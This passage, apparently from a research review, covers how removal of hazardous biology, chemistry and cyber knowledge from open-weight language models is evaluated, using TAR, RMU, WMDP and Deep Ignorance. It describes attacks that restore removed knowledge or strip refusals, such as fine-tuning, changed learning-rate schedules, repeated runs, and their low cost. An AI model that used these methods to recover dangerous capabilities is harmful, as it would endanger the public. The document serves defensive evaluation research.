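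A shared toolkit would be most useful if researchers also reported the score after different amounts of training, from a few dozen steps to at least the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used. They should report these scores separately for training on unrelated text, general text on the subject and the forget set. If the score rises early in training on unrelated text, this suggests that the knowledge was hidden. If it rises only after long training on the forget set, a developer can estimate roughly how much training it takes to restore the knowledge.

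## Attacks that the evaluation did not include

An evaluation can report only what its own attacks recovered. An adversary can run the same attacks and any others, so the most that someone could recover is at least as much as the evaluation found:

best score from the tested attacks ≤ best score from all possible attacks

The result is therefore a lower bound, and further testing can raise it but can't turn it into an upper bound. Suppose an evaluator picked 26 attacks at random from everything an adversary might try, and all of them failed. The evaluator could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 11% of possible attacks work, because 0.89²⁶ is about 5%, and the adversary needs just one that works. Real evaluators mostly run published attacks instead of picking at random. They also can't try everything. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*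 points out that there are more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe.

Evaluators use held-out attacks, which the developer did not use to build or tune the defence, to learn about attacks they haven't run. If the defence survives these, it probably generalises beyond its training attacks. But someone on the project, often one of the people who designed the defence, still had to think of each held-out attack. No test can include an unforeseen attack, meaning one that nobody on the project thought of. A held-out attack is a good substitute for an unforeseen one only if it differs a lot from the training attacks and the developers didn't adjust the defence after seeing the result.

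### How TAR trains against attacks

TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a useful case because they published which attacks they trained against and which they tested. They also reported what happened when they added a test attack to the training.

TAR begins with an ordinary unlearning step similar to RMU. This step alone gives little protection. It lowered the biology score of Llama-3-8B to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks brought it back to 61.6% on average. The second stage consists of 750 rounds of training against simulated attacks. In each round, the software fine-tunes the model for 64 steps as an attacker would and checks at several points how well the attack is going. It then returns to the weights from before the attack and adjusts them so that similar attacks will go worse. The training minimises:

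total loss = λ × average tampering loss after the simulated attacks + retain loss

The tampering loss is lowest when the attacked model gives every possible next token in hazardous text equal probability. Tamirisa and colleagues also tried maximising the attacker's training loss, but the model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. Maximising the model's uncertainty eventually disrupted all 64 steps. The weight λ sets the importance of resistance relative to general ability. Raising it from 1 to 4 lowered the average biology score after attack from 39.9% to 35.2%, but also lowered general accuracy from 62.5% to 54.7%.

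The training used only six simulated attacks in each domain, each of which ran for 64 steps and adjusted every weight in the model. The test used 26 attacks in biology and 24 in each of the other domains, and each ran for 500 steps. The test attacks varied the text, the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), the learning rate (the size of those changes) and the batch size. Some used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. General accuracy in the table is the average on MMLU subjects unrelated to the hazard.

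| Domain | Hazard score, no defence | RMU, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | General accuracy, no defence | General accuracy, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cyber | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

After the attacks, the RMU model had 88% of the undefended model's above-chance biology score, while the TAR model had 22%. Making the model resistant with TAR also reduced its general ability, and the biology version lost 30% of its above-chance general accuracy. It could still be customised for ordinary uses. Fine-tuning it on economics texts raised its economics score by five points and its hazardous biology score by only two.

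When TAR did stop an attack, the attacked model usually had low general accuracy too. Tamirisa and colleagues reasonably regard this as a problem for the attacker, but the attacker can also infer from the low accuracy that the training went wrong and that different settings might work better. They acknowledged that TAR was less reliable against parameter-efficient fine-tuning and against some learning rates outside the range used in its training. These tests differed most from the simulated attacks, so they are probably a better guide to unforeseen attacks than the successes are.

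### When a test attack becomes a training attack

An earlier version of TAR was vulnerable to a two-stage attack, in which the attacker fine-tunes the model on harmless text and hazardous text one after the other. The two versions of this attack in the test raised the biology score to an average of 58.7%, which restored 74% of the original margin above chance. Tamirisa and colleagues then added a short two-stage attack to the training and repeated the test. The last row of the table is calculated from the other two.

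| Biology score after attack | Two-stage attack left out of training | Two-stage attack included |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 2 two-stage attacks | 58.7% | 29.7% |
| Average of all 26 attacks | 44.9% | 35.2% |
| Average of the other 24 attacks | 43.8% | 35.7% |

Besides fixing one weakness, the change made the other 24 attacks about eight points less successful. The 29.7% is evidence of some generalisation, because the test attacks were nearly eight times as long as the simulated one and used the two kinds of text in the opposite order.

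Even so, the 29.7% figure doesn't measure how well TAR resists a type of attack that its developers had not prepared for. The 58.7% figure is still the best evidence of that, because the model had not yet been trained against the two-stage attack, just as it will not have been trained against the next new type of attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues were right to fix the weakness, since a developer who finds a successful attack should defend against it. But an attack is no longer held out once the defence has been changed to stop it, so the developer then needs a new one. They chose many of their test attacks early in the project and added others that had broken intermediate versions, so the final list includes attacks that had already shaped the defence. Data filtering, which O'Brien and colleagues tested, has less of this problem because it involves no simulated attacks.

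### Average and worst-case results

An average over many attacks can hide the few that work. Suppose 24 attacks leave a model at 25% and two raise it to 70%. The average is 28.5%, which looks like near-complete removal, but an adversary would choose one of the two and get 70%. If the evaluator added 26 more failed attacks, the average would drop to 26.7%, although the model would be no safer.

TAR's results are open to this problem. Of the 26 biology attacks, 20 fine-tune the model on the same collection of text with different settings, and only two use parameter-efficient fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) made this criticism of the original TAR paper, which averaged over 28 attacks. Only two of the 28 used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which largely broke the defence, as Tamirisa and colleagues had already reported.

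The highest score is a better guide to security, but it is biased upward, because the best of many attacks will owe part of its score to luck. If 26 attacks all left a model guessing, and their errors were independent, the best would score about 27.4% on the 1,273 biology questions and about 29% on the 408 chemistry questions. That bias is small compared with a score of 60%, but it matters when a paper reports a recovery of only two or three percentage points. Evaluators can remove the bias by choosing the best attack on one half of the questions and reporting its score on the other half.

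### The re-examination of TAR

Qi and colleagues, at Princeton University and Google, tested the biology model that TAR's developers released. The original TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues' attacks ran for 1,000 steps and mostly used the kind of fine-tuning that TAR was supposed to withstand.

Qi and colleagues first ran three of the original attacks five times each, using the original code and changing only the random order in which the model saw the training text. The original paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third partly succeeded, scoring about 45%. The published scores were within the range that Qi and colleagues obtained, but the best run of every attack scored above 60%, not far below the model's score before any removal.

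An adversary can exploit this variation simply by trying again. If an attack succeeds in a share p of runs, the chance of at least one success in k runs is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attack that works one time in five will probably fail in a single test, but an adversary who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. The evaluator should therefore repeat each attack and report the best run as well as the average.

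Small changes to the attack made it more reliable. Replacing the developers' own training program with a standard, widely used one generally made the attacks more stable and more successful. Changing how the learning rate rose and fell during training had the same effect and required no noticeable extra computation. Qi and colleagues found the second change by examining how TAR worked. They saw that the attacker's training loss jumped in the first few steps and suspected that very large weight changes were ruining the model at that point. An attack that avoided the jump recovered most of the biology score every time.

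This is an adaptive attack, one designed for a particular defence by someone who has studied it. Adaptive attacks are probably the closest an evaluator can get to unforeseen ones, because a serious adversary would study the defence too. Most of TAR's 28 attacks were variations on a standard recipe, and one attack based on an understanding of the defence was more informative than another dozen variations would have been.

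Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the model only on TAR's retain text. The hazardous biology score largely recovered, so the model had probably kept much of the knowledge. Fine-tuning on general encyclopedia text is a slightly cleaner test, because the retain text came from a collection selected for its relevance to biology and might have taught the model something useful.

The way the questions were asked also affected the scores. The first released version of TAR scored near chance in the standard WMDP format. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its written answers, it scored above 45% without fine-tuning. The second version did not have this weakness, but it often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense, even when asked what microbiology is.

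The damage extended well beyond biology.

| Test | Original model | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 56.1% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests answered) | 22.2% | 32.2% |

The MMLU score, the kind of test used in the original paper, was a poor indicator of the collapse in mathematics. Much of that collapse came from incoherent output, so it doesn't mean that the model had forgotten arithmetic. The last row is also worrying, because a model that was meant to be safer had become more likely to answer harmful requests in general, perhaps because the new training had weakened its earlier refusal training.

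### The developers' reply

Tamirisa and colleagues found two faults and revised their paper. One of the retain datasets contained a significant amount of material the model was supposed to forget, so the training had preserved some of the knowledge it was meant to remove. They cleaned the data and trained new models, which fixed the weakness to the chat format.

The other fault was in the software that loaded the training text. It replaced the researchers' chosen random seed with a default one, so even test attacks that appeared to be held out used only orders of text that had already occurred in the simulated attacks during training. After fixing this, Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR's resistance varied at 1,000 steps but was consistent across different orders at 500. Their revised results use 500-step attacks, each averaged over three runs, and they now claim resistance to hundreds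 of steps.

The reply and the re-examination are consistent on most of the facts. By default, Qi and colleagues reported results for the retrained model, so the corrections do not undo their findings, and the revised claim of 500 steps is compatible with successful attacks at 1,000. The remaining dispute is over how much it is worth to resist 500 steps. Qi and colleagues estimated the computing for most of their 1,000-step attacks at roughly 0.9 exaFLOPs. At the prices in the protein study, that is about $3, so going from 500 steps to 1,000 would cost an attacker roughly $1.50. TAR is a real advance over RMU, which failed against most of the same attacks, but a defence that costs so little to overcome would deter few people who had the necessary text and skill.

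The gap between the original and revised claims is typical of the field. According to *TamperBench*, a review of earlier work found that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while in other researchers' tests the best defences withstood several hundred.

### Whether known attacks predict unknown ones

Evaluators would not need to anticipate every attack if the success of some attacks reliably predicted the success of others. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* tested this on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B from which eight unlearning methods had removed biology knowledge to different degrees. Che, Casper and their co-authors attacked each version with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, using the prompt attacks to represent attacks that nobody had foreseen.

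Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also contributed a private attack that the researchers who built the defences could not see, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65. This was a fairer test of unforeseen attacks than most, because different groups designed the attack and the defences. The result supports the engineering practice of testing a structure under heavier loads than it is expected to carry.

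Fine-tuning gave a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve, but milder tampering better predicted which models were weakest against prompts. This tampering included disturbing the model's activations, deleting some of its weights and fine-tuning it on harmless text. The correlations were weaker for the institute's private attack, though they remained for weight deletion and harmless fine-tuning. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in success across all 11 attacks, so many of the attacks probably exploited related weaknesses.

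All 65 models came from the same original model, and most were snapshots from the same few training runs, so they are far from 65 independent cases. A larger limitation is that the evaluation used tampering attacks to predict the effects of prompt attacks. Someone releasing an open-weight model needs to know whether familiar tampering attacks predict unfamiliar ones. The results are less encouraging on this question, because effects varied considerably even among attacks that fine-tuned models on hazardous or related text.

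In the same experiments, every attack used at most 16 steps of fine-tuning, and only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised TAR's biology score by more than ten points. The other methods did far worse, and for six of the eight a single step added more than 25 points. But TAR scored only 1.2 out of 10 for conversation, against 7.8 for the original model. This makes its resistance to attack less impressive, because a model that can barely hold a conversation has little worth recovering and is easy to protect.

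### Adaptive and worst-case testing in 2026

Newer evaluations search more thoroughly for effective attacks. For each combination of model and attack, *TamperBench* tries 40 settings and keeps the most harmful result that lowers the model's general accuracy by no more than a tenth. This limit excludes attacks that produce a compliant but useless model. *TamperBench* reports both the worst case and the average over malicious attacks, which gives some idea of how long an adversary would have to search. These tests concern refusals, so they don't directly show how well knowledge removal works.

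One of its experiments shows that a defence tuned to a known attack can fail against a stronger one. The researchers tuned a defence called Booster to withstand a deliberately weak form of fine-tuning. On Qwen3-8B, this cut the harmfulness score under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Judged by that attack alone, the defence would have looked excellent, but under full-strength fine-tuning, every defence they had tuned in this way scored at least 0.82.

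Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, set a stricter standard for removal itself. Working at Reflection, they required a method to satisfy two conditions:

highest score over all attacks within a budget and all question formats ≤ a set limit

loss of other abilities ≤ a second limit

Existing methods were tested on harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as capital cities, film directors and the programming language Perl, and none passed.

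Including question formats in the worst-case test changed the result. Proud and Fram trained two models to refuse questions about geography, and both refused all 159 test questions. They then had a much smaller model suggest possible answers and asked the defended models whether each one was right. When the correct answer was among the suggestions, the defended models picked it 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the undefended model. The defended models clearly still had the knowledge, but the attack wasn't useful in practice, because over all 159 questions it did no better than taking the small model's most frequent answer. A worst-case test of a dangerous subject should therefore also check how much the attacker could have learned without the protected model.

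Proud and Fram also tested whether resistance to an anticipated attack carries over to a different one. They trained models to keep refusing after an attacker disables the internal signal associated with refusal. Under such attacks, these models still refused at least 89% of the time, while models with ordinary refusal training stopped refusing altogether. Fine-tuning then removed most refusals from both groups within eight steps, the smallest number they measured. This experiment also concerned refusal, but it clearly shows that a defence can be strong against the attack its developers anticipated and still be weak against a common alternative.

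A failed attack is informative only if the same attack can succeed elsewhere. Proud and Fram tested a method that first locates the relevant part of the network, but decided not to report recovery attacks on it. Their attacks had failed to restore even half of what RMU, a method with well-known weaknesses, had removed from the same model. Without that comparison, they could have credited the new method with resisting attacks that were simply too weak. Every evaluation of removal could include such a control with little extra work, by running each attack on a model whose removal is known to be shallow.

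Using a wider range of attacks might improve defences as well as tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) observes that existing methods each train against a narrow class of tampering and suggests that more variety could make resistance more general. TAR's two-stage result supports this, since adding one new type of attack improved resistance to the others. But the variety would have to extend beyond fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights, because they can manipulate its prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources.

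A mathematical guarantee that attackers could recover the removed knowledge only slowly would be better than any list of attacks. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the amount of information left in a model at release can't by itself provide this guarantee. A guarantee would also have to constrain how the attacker's training proceeds, which is difficult when the attacker chooses the training.

Until such a guarantee exists, developers can make narrower claims. Qi and colleagues compare such claims to the ratings given to safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, but the rating does not cover other tools or longer attempts. To make a similar claim about a language model, developers would report the types of attack, the number of tokens, the number of repeated runs and the highest score that any run reached.

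### From biology to other domains

Models trained with TAR scored low after attack in all three hazard domains, which is some evidence that the method isn't limited to biology. But Tamirisa and colleagues trained a separate model for each domain, with its own hazardous text and simulated attacks. They did not show that one model can resist recovery in all three domains at once, or that training against biology attacks gives any protection in chemistry or cybersecurity.

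The evidence outside biology is also weaker than it looks in the table. Only the biology test included attacks with hazardous text that wasn't used to train the defence, because the researchers couldn't find equally good held-out text for the other domains. The undefended models also started much closer to chance in those domains. In chemistry, the TAR model scored slightly lower after the attacks than before them, a difference well within the margin of error on 408 questions.

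Independent testing has also concentrated on biology. When Qi and colleagues did their work, TAR's developers had released only the biology model, and Che, Casper and their co-authors removed only biology knowledge. The low scores in chemistry and cyber therefore rest mainly on the developers' own attacks, and that kind of evidence proved too optimistic in biology.

Cyber may also behave differently. Proud and Fram used the same family of unlearning methods to remove facts about film directors and the ability to write Perl. When they changed more than one layer of the network, they could usually find a point at which the facts were gone and other abilities were intact, but they rarely found one for Perl. In one closely monitored run, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell from 46% to 11% in six training steps, so there was almost no chance to stop at the right moment. Much of hacking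 is programming, so a method that cleanly removes facts about viruses may still do a lot of damage to other abilities when a developer applies it to cyber.

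## Repeating a published result when the data are restricted

Qi and colleagues could re-examine TAR in biology because its developers had released the biology model. In chemistry they would have had neither a model to attack nor the texts used to train it. How thoroughly outsiders can check a removal depends on what the developers release, and developers may have good reason to withhold some material when the domain is hazardous.

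### Four levels of checking

A rerun repeats the original experiment with the original materials. It can catch mistakes in the code or the reporting, but it will reproduce any fault in the data.

Testing the released model means asking it new questions or running new attacks on it. This can show how well that model is protected, but not whether the same method would work if repeated.

An outsider can also apply the published method to texts they have collected themselves. If the result holds, this is better evidence for the method than a successful rerun on the original data, because the result no longer depends on one collection. A failure is harder to interpret, since either the method or the new texts could be the cause.

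Without enough material for any of these, an outsider can only read the claim and check that its numbers are consistent.

| | Questions | Forget texts | Retain texts | Attack texts | Code | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Original | Original | Original | Original | Original | Starting model |
| Test the released model | Original or new | Not needed | Not needed | Needed for fine-tuning attacks | For testing only | Defended model, ideally the undefended one too |
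| Repeat with different data | Original or new | New | Original or new | New | Original or rewritten | Starting model |
| Read the claim | None | None | None | None | None | None |

Data filtering fits this table less neatly than unlearning. Training begins from scratch, so there is no starting model, and a rerun needs the whole training collection as well as the texts that define the hazard. A rerun is also expensive. O'Brien and colleagues used about 15,600 GPU hours for each model, or five days on 128 H100 chips, which comes to about $63,000 at the $4 an hour assumed in the protein study. Most outsiders will therefore test the released models, although they could in principle rerun the study.

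### What outsiders can obtain

| Material | WMDP | TAR | Deep Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Public, except 122 on biology | WMDP's public questions | WMDP's public biology questions and two public sets derived from them |
| Biology forget texts | Gated | Taken from public collections | WMDP's gated texts; filtered-out documents withheld |
| Chemistry forget texts | None | Withheld | Not covered |
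| Cyber forget texts | Public | Taken from a public website | Not covered |
| Retain texts | Public | Taken from public collections | Unfiltered training collection public |
| Texts for fine-tuning attacks | Public (cyber only) | Biology partly gated, chemistry withheld, cyber from a public website | Gated biology texts, public encyclopedia text |
| Code | Public | Public | Public |
| Defended models | Public | Only biology released when Qi and colleagues tested it | Public |

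WMDP's biology forget set consists of 24,453 papers. Researchers can apply for access through a form from the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora*. They give their name, email address, institutions and collaborators, and agree not to share the texts without permission. Applicants without an institution can say so on the form. O'Brien and colleagues report that researchers can also apply through Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets.

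Approved applicants still don't have the keywords that Li and colleagues used to keep hazardous topics out of the general biology papers, or a list of which paper each question came from. O'Brien and colleagues note that Li and colleagues published neither. Without the list, other researchers can't easily remove the papers that contain the answers before using the rest in an attack.

O'Brien and colleagues released 18 models, including the unfiltered one, which makes a fair comparison possible. The unfiltered model's page, EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*, includes commands for running the model. As a precaution, the team withheld the documents its filters removed.

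Most of the withheld text is probably harmless. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the roughly 410 million documents in the main training text, or about 35 million. In a test on labelled documents, only 44% of the documents the keyword search flagged were about the hazardous topics. Documents on those topics made up more than a third of the test set and must be far rarer on the web, so the share of flagged documents that were hazardous was probably even lower in the real collection.

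Withholding the removed documents makes it harder to find out how much ordinary medicine the filtered models missed in training. A well-funded outsider could approximately reconstruct what was removed, since the unfiltered collection and the filtering code are public. Withholding the documents mainly keeps attackers from getting a collection that is already sorted.

### Where TAR's texts came from

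TAR's biology forget texts are less hazardous than its purpose might suggest. Tamirisa and colleagues used a language model to label passages from the Pile, a large public text collection, as about cell biology or not. This gave 7,558 passages for the forget set and 42,426 for the retain set. They added 54,258 short passages from Camel AI's public biology dataset to the forget set. An outsider can collect similar text, though a different labelling model would classify some passages differently.

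The held-out attack text, however, was WMDP's gated biology forget set, cut into 598,933 short pieces. Other researchers therefore need approval to repeat the only TAR attacks that used hazardous text from outside the defence's own training data.

For cyber, Tamirisa and colleagues downloaded write-ups from CTFtime, a website about hacking competitions. They dropped very short ones and lost others to download errors, which left just over 18,000. Someone repeating the download would probably get a slightly different set, because websites change and errors rarely recur on the same pages.

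The chemistry texts are private. Tamirisa and colleagues describe them only as text about hazardous chemical security, and don't give their size, their origin or how to request them. They used these texts in both the simulated attacks during training and the attacks in the final test, so outsiders can't reproduce TAR's score of 27.1% in chemistry after those attacks. Outsiders could train a new chemistry model on their own texts, but if it resisted attacks less well, they couldn't tell whether TAR had failed or their texts were worse.

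### Why attack texts matter as much as forget texts

Poor forget texts usually make a removal look bad, and the researcher notices because the hazard score stays high. If the attack texts are poor, the attack fails and the removal looks good, because the result looks the same as it would with a strong defence.

O'Brien and colleagues' experiments show how large this error could be. Training the filtered models on encyclopedia text, with the same settings as the main attack, restored none of the filtered knowledge. A replicator who had only that text might have concluded that no amount of training could undo filtering, when the attack had failed because it used the wrong text.

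Two attacks can also train for the same number of steps on very different amounts of text. The forget set contains about 150 million tokens, and the original attack trained on it twice. Someone who had collected a tenth as much text would have to go through it twenty times to train for as long. A paper would report both attacks as 10,000 steps, but a model generally learns less from the twentieth reading of a document than from a new one. Replicators should therefore report how much distinct text they used as well as the number of steps.

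The original texts may also make the attack look more effective than it is. WMDP's forget set includes papers that the question writers used, so some of the recovered score could come from learning answers to the benchmark's questions. New texts would probably contain fewer of those answers. A smaller recovery in a replication might then mean that the defence was stronger, that the new texts were worse training material, or only that they contained fewer of the answers.

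A replicator could use the released Deep Ignorance models to tell these explanations apart. Before attacking a new defence, they could fine-tune one of the filtered models on the substitute texts and compare the rise in its score with the published rise. A much slower rise would mean that the substitute was a weaker attack on that test. A model with shallow unlearning would be a poor choice for this check because even encyclopedia text can restore its knowledge, so almost any substitute would seem good enough.

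Even with good texts, published attacks are hard to compare. O'Brien and colleagues collected reported details of earlier fine-tuning attacks on open-weight models with over a billion parameters. Their own fine-tuning used more distinct examples and more steps than any of these attacks, but the models, texts, batch sizes and passage lengths all varied, so they consider the comparison rough.

### When the benchmark changes

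Two published WMDP scores may come from different versions of the questions. Li and colleagues corrected the cyber questions on March 8, 2024, within days of publishing the paper, because they had made a mistake in randomising the order of the answers. Such a mistake can matter because some models choose one letter more often than the others. If the correct answers cluster on that letter, a model without the relevant knowledge will score above the 25% expected from random guessing.

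A larger revision followed on April 23. Li and colleagues fixed formatting and character errors and removed some cyber questions whose length made testing difficult. They also removed some biology questions for "insufficient dual-use potential", crediting people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI for their help. The total fell from 4,157 to 3,668, with 247 questions removed from biology, 238 from cyber and four from chemistry. The repository contains no specific reason for the chemistry removals.

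The revision changed the scores of models that nobody had altered.

| Untouched model | Test | 4,157-question version | 3,668-question version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | 65.5% | 63.7% |
| Zephyr-7B | WMDP cyber | 42.9% | 44.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | MMLU | 58.5% | 58.1% |
| Yi-34B | WMDP biology | 76.3% | 75.3% |
| Yi-34B | WMDP cyber | 45.8% | 49.7% |
| Yi-34B | MMLU | 72.9% | 72.6% |

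The biology scores fell and the cyber scores rose, which fits the reasons given. If removing questions were the only change, Zephyr's totals would imply that it answered about 75% of the deleted biology questions correctly, but only about 34% of the deleted cyber questions. So the deleted biology questions seem to have been easy and the deleted cyber questions hard.

The MMLU scores also changed, although this revision didn't alter MMLU. Something else must have been different, perhaps the testing software. Li and colleagues name the version they used for the revised results, lm-evaluation-harness 0.4.2, and other researchers should name theirs too.

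These shifts are too small to hide a large removal, but some claimed effects are smaller than the shifts. The cyber score in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* fell by about one point. Yi's score rose by almost four points between versions with no change to the model, so anyone comparing a "before" score from one version with an "after" score from the other could easily report an effect that didn't exist.

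Li and colleagues replaced CUT with RMU on the same day as the larger revision, describing RMU as simpler and similar in performance. CUT built its unlearning direction from topic keywords, whereas RMU uses a random one. On Zephyr, CUT removed 89% of the above-chance biology score on the original questions, and RMU removed 84% on the revised ones. Because the questions and the method changed together, the published results can't show how much each contributed to the difference. The revised paper still contains a chart comparing unlearning methods on the original questions, so citing "the WMDP paper" doesn't identify which version of the questions was used.

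Texts and models also have versions. The Center for AI Safety's list of hosted material, *WMDP Benchmark*, dates the latest update of the biology forget set to May 2025, more than a year after the questions were last changed. TAR's developers retrained their models after outsiders found weaknesses. In *Deep Ignorance*, the model called "Weak Filter" in the main results was trained with the strict keyword filter for most of its training and with the weaker filter only at the end. Another released model has "weak filter" in its name because it was trained with the weaker filter throughout, so a replicator could easily download the wrong one.

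Small differences between scores are normal even when nothing important has changed. O'Brien and colleagues report scores of 43.0%, 43.2% and 43.6% for their unfiltered model on the same 868 questions. That range is about five questions, so an outsider who gets a score half a point away from the published one has probably repeated the result successfully.

### Gated texts and released weights

Gated access is the closest substitute for publishing the data, because it lets approved researchers use the same texts as the original study. O'Brien and colleagues relied on it to build their filter and run their main attack. It is a small burden for legitimate researchers, as long as the people who manage access keep answering applications.

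Gated access can't restore open criticism of the data. A researcher who finds mislabelled papers in WMDP's forget set may describe the problem but needs permission to publish a corrected set, and every reader who wants to check the correction has to apply for access too. Gating also can't help with material that its owners don't offer at all, such as TAR's chemistry texts or WMDP's 122 private questions.

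Released weights let outsiders try attacks that the developers never considered, without the original training texts. This is how Qi and colleagues found weaknesses in TAR. But outsiders can learn little from the weights about why a defence fails. One cause of TAR's problems was hazardous material in a retain set, which someone with only the weights could have suspected but not confirmed.

Outsiders also can't judge how reliable a training method is from a single model. If a method works in only one training run out of five, its developers might release the successful model, and every outside test of it would be favourable. Releasing several models trained in the same way would help. The cost would be modest for unlearning and high for filtering.

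Developers also can't responsibly publish the weights of some models. O'Brien and colleagues could release an unfiltered comparison model because it was weaker than open models already available. A company with a much more capable model might be willing to release the filtered version, but releasing the unfiltered one for comparison would defeat the purpose of filtering.

### Hidden tests run by a third party

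A third party could hold the restricted material, test the models developers submit, and return the scores without showing anyone the questions. This arrangement would suit WMDP's 122 private questions and let outsiders use them to test newer methods.

The third party could also hold attack texts. For example, it could fine-tune each submitted model on TAR's private chemistry texts and report only the score afterwards. Outsiders could then test new chemistry defences against the same attack without anyone publishing the texts. This would probably help more than another set of hidden chemistry questions, because 408 chemistry questions are already public but there is no public standard attack.

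The third party would have to allow only one submission or report every one. Suppose a developer submits ten versions of a model to the 122-question test, and each has a true score of 31%. If the errors in their measured scores are independent, the lowest of the ten will be about 25% on average, and the developer could use it to claim that the knowledge had been removed.

A hidden test makes independent scoring possible again, but outsiders still can't examine the questions behind the score. Picking the longest answer may raise scores on the 122 private questions, as it does on the public ones, and a third party that only ran the test might not notice. The people who keep the test would need to check for such shortcuts and publish the results, including the score a model gets when it sees only the answer options.

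### Harmless stand-in subjects

Researchers can avoid data restrictions by removing a model's knowledge of a harmless subject instead. They can then publish the questions, the forget texts, the attack texts and the models. Li and colleagues provide material for three such tests, on economics, law and physics, with more than 1,000 questions in total. The forget texts are paragraphs from openly licensed textbooks, ranging from high school to graduate level.

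For each subject, Li and colleagues also measured a neighbour that the model was supposed to keep. The results below are for Zephyr-7B.

| Subject removed | Before | After CUT | After RMU | Neighbour to keep | Before | After CUT | After RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 56.7% | 22.9% | 27.8% | Jurisprudence | 71.3% | 32.4% | 37.0% |
| Economics | 60.2% | 29.0% | 27.3% | Econometrics | 45.6% | 36.8% | 41.2% |
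| Physics | 38.8% | 22.2% | 27.0% | Mathematics | 34.6% | 33.5% | 29.2% |

Both methods lowered scores on law to near chance but also removed most of the model's knowledge of jurisprudence, much as removing hazardous biology also removed introductory virology. Someone who had seen only the law result could have predicted that these methods would damage the subjects closest to hazardous biology.

Physics is less useful because Zephyr initially scored less than 14 points above chance, so there was little physics knowledge to remove. The physics results also show that a conclusion can depend on the version of the method. CUT barely affected mathematics, while RMU removed more than half of the above-chance score in mathematics. With economics, RMU did less harm to the neighbouring subject than CUT did. The neighbouring subjects have at most a few hundred questions each, so chance may explain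 part of these differences, but "similar performance" on WMDP clearly didn't guarantee similar side effects on other subjects.

Public stand-in texts are useful for other checks too. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned TAR's chemistry model on the economics texts, as they had done with the biology model. Its economics score rose from 58.6% to 62.8%, while its hazardous chemistry score stayed near chance. An outsider could repeat this with the same texts if the developers released the chemistry model.

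A stand-in domain can't replace evidence about the hazard itself. A model learns law and economics from news, fiction and conversation as well as from textbooks, whereas much of the knowledge in WMDP's biology section comes from specialised papers. Filtering might therefore work much better on hazardous virology than a test on law would suggest. An attacker would also find replacement texts far more easily for law than for virology. Medicine, capital cities and film directors, which other researchers have used as stand-ins, have some of the same problems.

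A closer stand-in would be a harmless subject about as specialised and as rare in training text as the hazardous one, such as the diseases of a single ornamental plant. Researchers could write questions at several levels of difficulty, publish the easier ones and keep the hardest private until after the removal. This would repeat WMDP's experiment with the 122 private questions, except that the researchers could publish their private questions at the end so that anyone could check the result.

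## How developers and outside evaluators test removal with unpublished data

A company that filters its own models' training text doesn't need a stand-in subject, because its staff can work with the hazardous documents directly. Outsiders must judge the result from what the company publishes or agrees to show them. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described such filtering. That same month, O'Brien and colleagues complained in *Deep Ignorance* that developers who reported filtering had not said precisely what they removed, how much they removed or how they judged success. Neither company fully provides these details, though Anthropic explains its test much better.

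### Anthropic's filtering experiment

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried to reduce what a model learns about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They used a classifier to score every training document for harmfulness and removed those that scored above a threshold.

To choose the classifier, they compared six methods, ranging from a search for the names of dangerous items to a large language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written instructions on what counts as harmful. They had no labelled documents for this comparison, so they had Claude write some. The harmless documents answered ordinary science questions from MMLU, and the harmful ones answered questions from WMDP. Chen and colleagues then scored each method by combining its precision P, the share of flagged documents that are harmful, with its recall R, the share of harmful documents that it flags:

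F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 but would have cost too much to run on a whole training collection. A much smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, scored 0.94. Chen and colleagues also tried a two-step filter that combined both models, but the model they trained on its output did slightly better on WMDP than one trained on unfiltered text. They suspect this happened because real training documents differ too much from the machine-written ones. They ended up using the small model alone. Companies can easily publish a filter's accuracy on test documents, but in this case it was a poor guide to the filter's effect on the trained model.

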